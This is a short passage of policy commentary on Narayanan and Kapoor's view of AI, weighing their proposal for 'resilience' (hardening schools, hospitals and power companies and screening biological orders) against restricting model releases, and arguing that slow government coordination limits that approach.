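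*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption but argues that they understate how far AI could change what it means to be human. That claim is too vague to test. Narayanan and Kapoor's own remedy, which they call resilience, raises a more practical difficulty. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies find and repair their weaknesses, and to screen orders for dangerous biological materials, instead of restricting which models companies may release. They expect restrictions to help for a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

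An advantage of resilience is that nobody needs to predict which model will cause trouble. But it requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government is bad at. The slowness that delays the use of AI also delays protection against it. A hospital that needs five years to approve a diagnostic program may need just as long to replace the old software that an AI agent could break into today.
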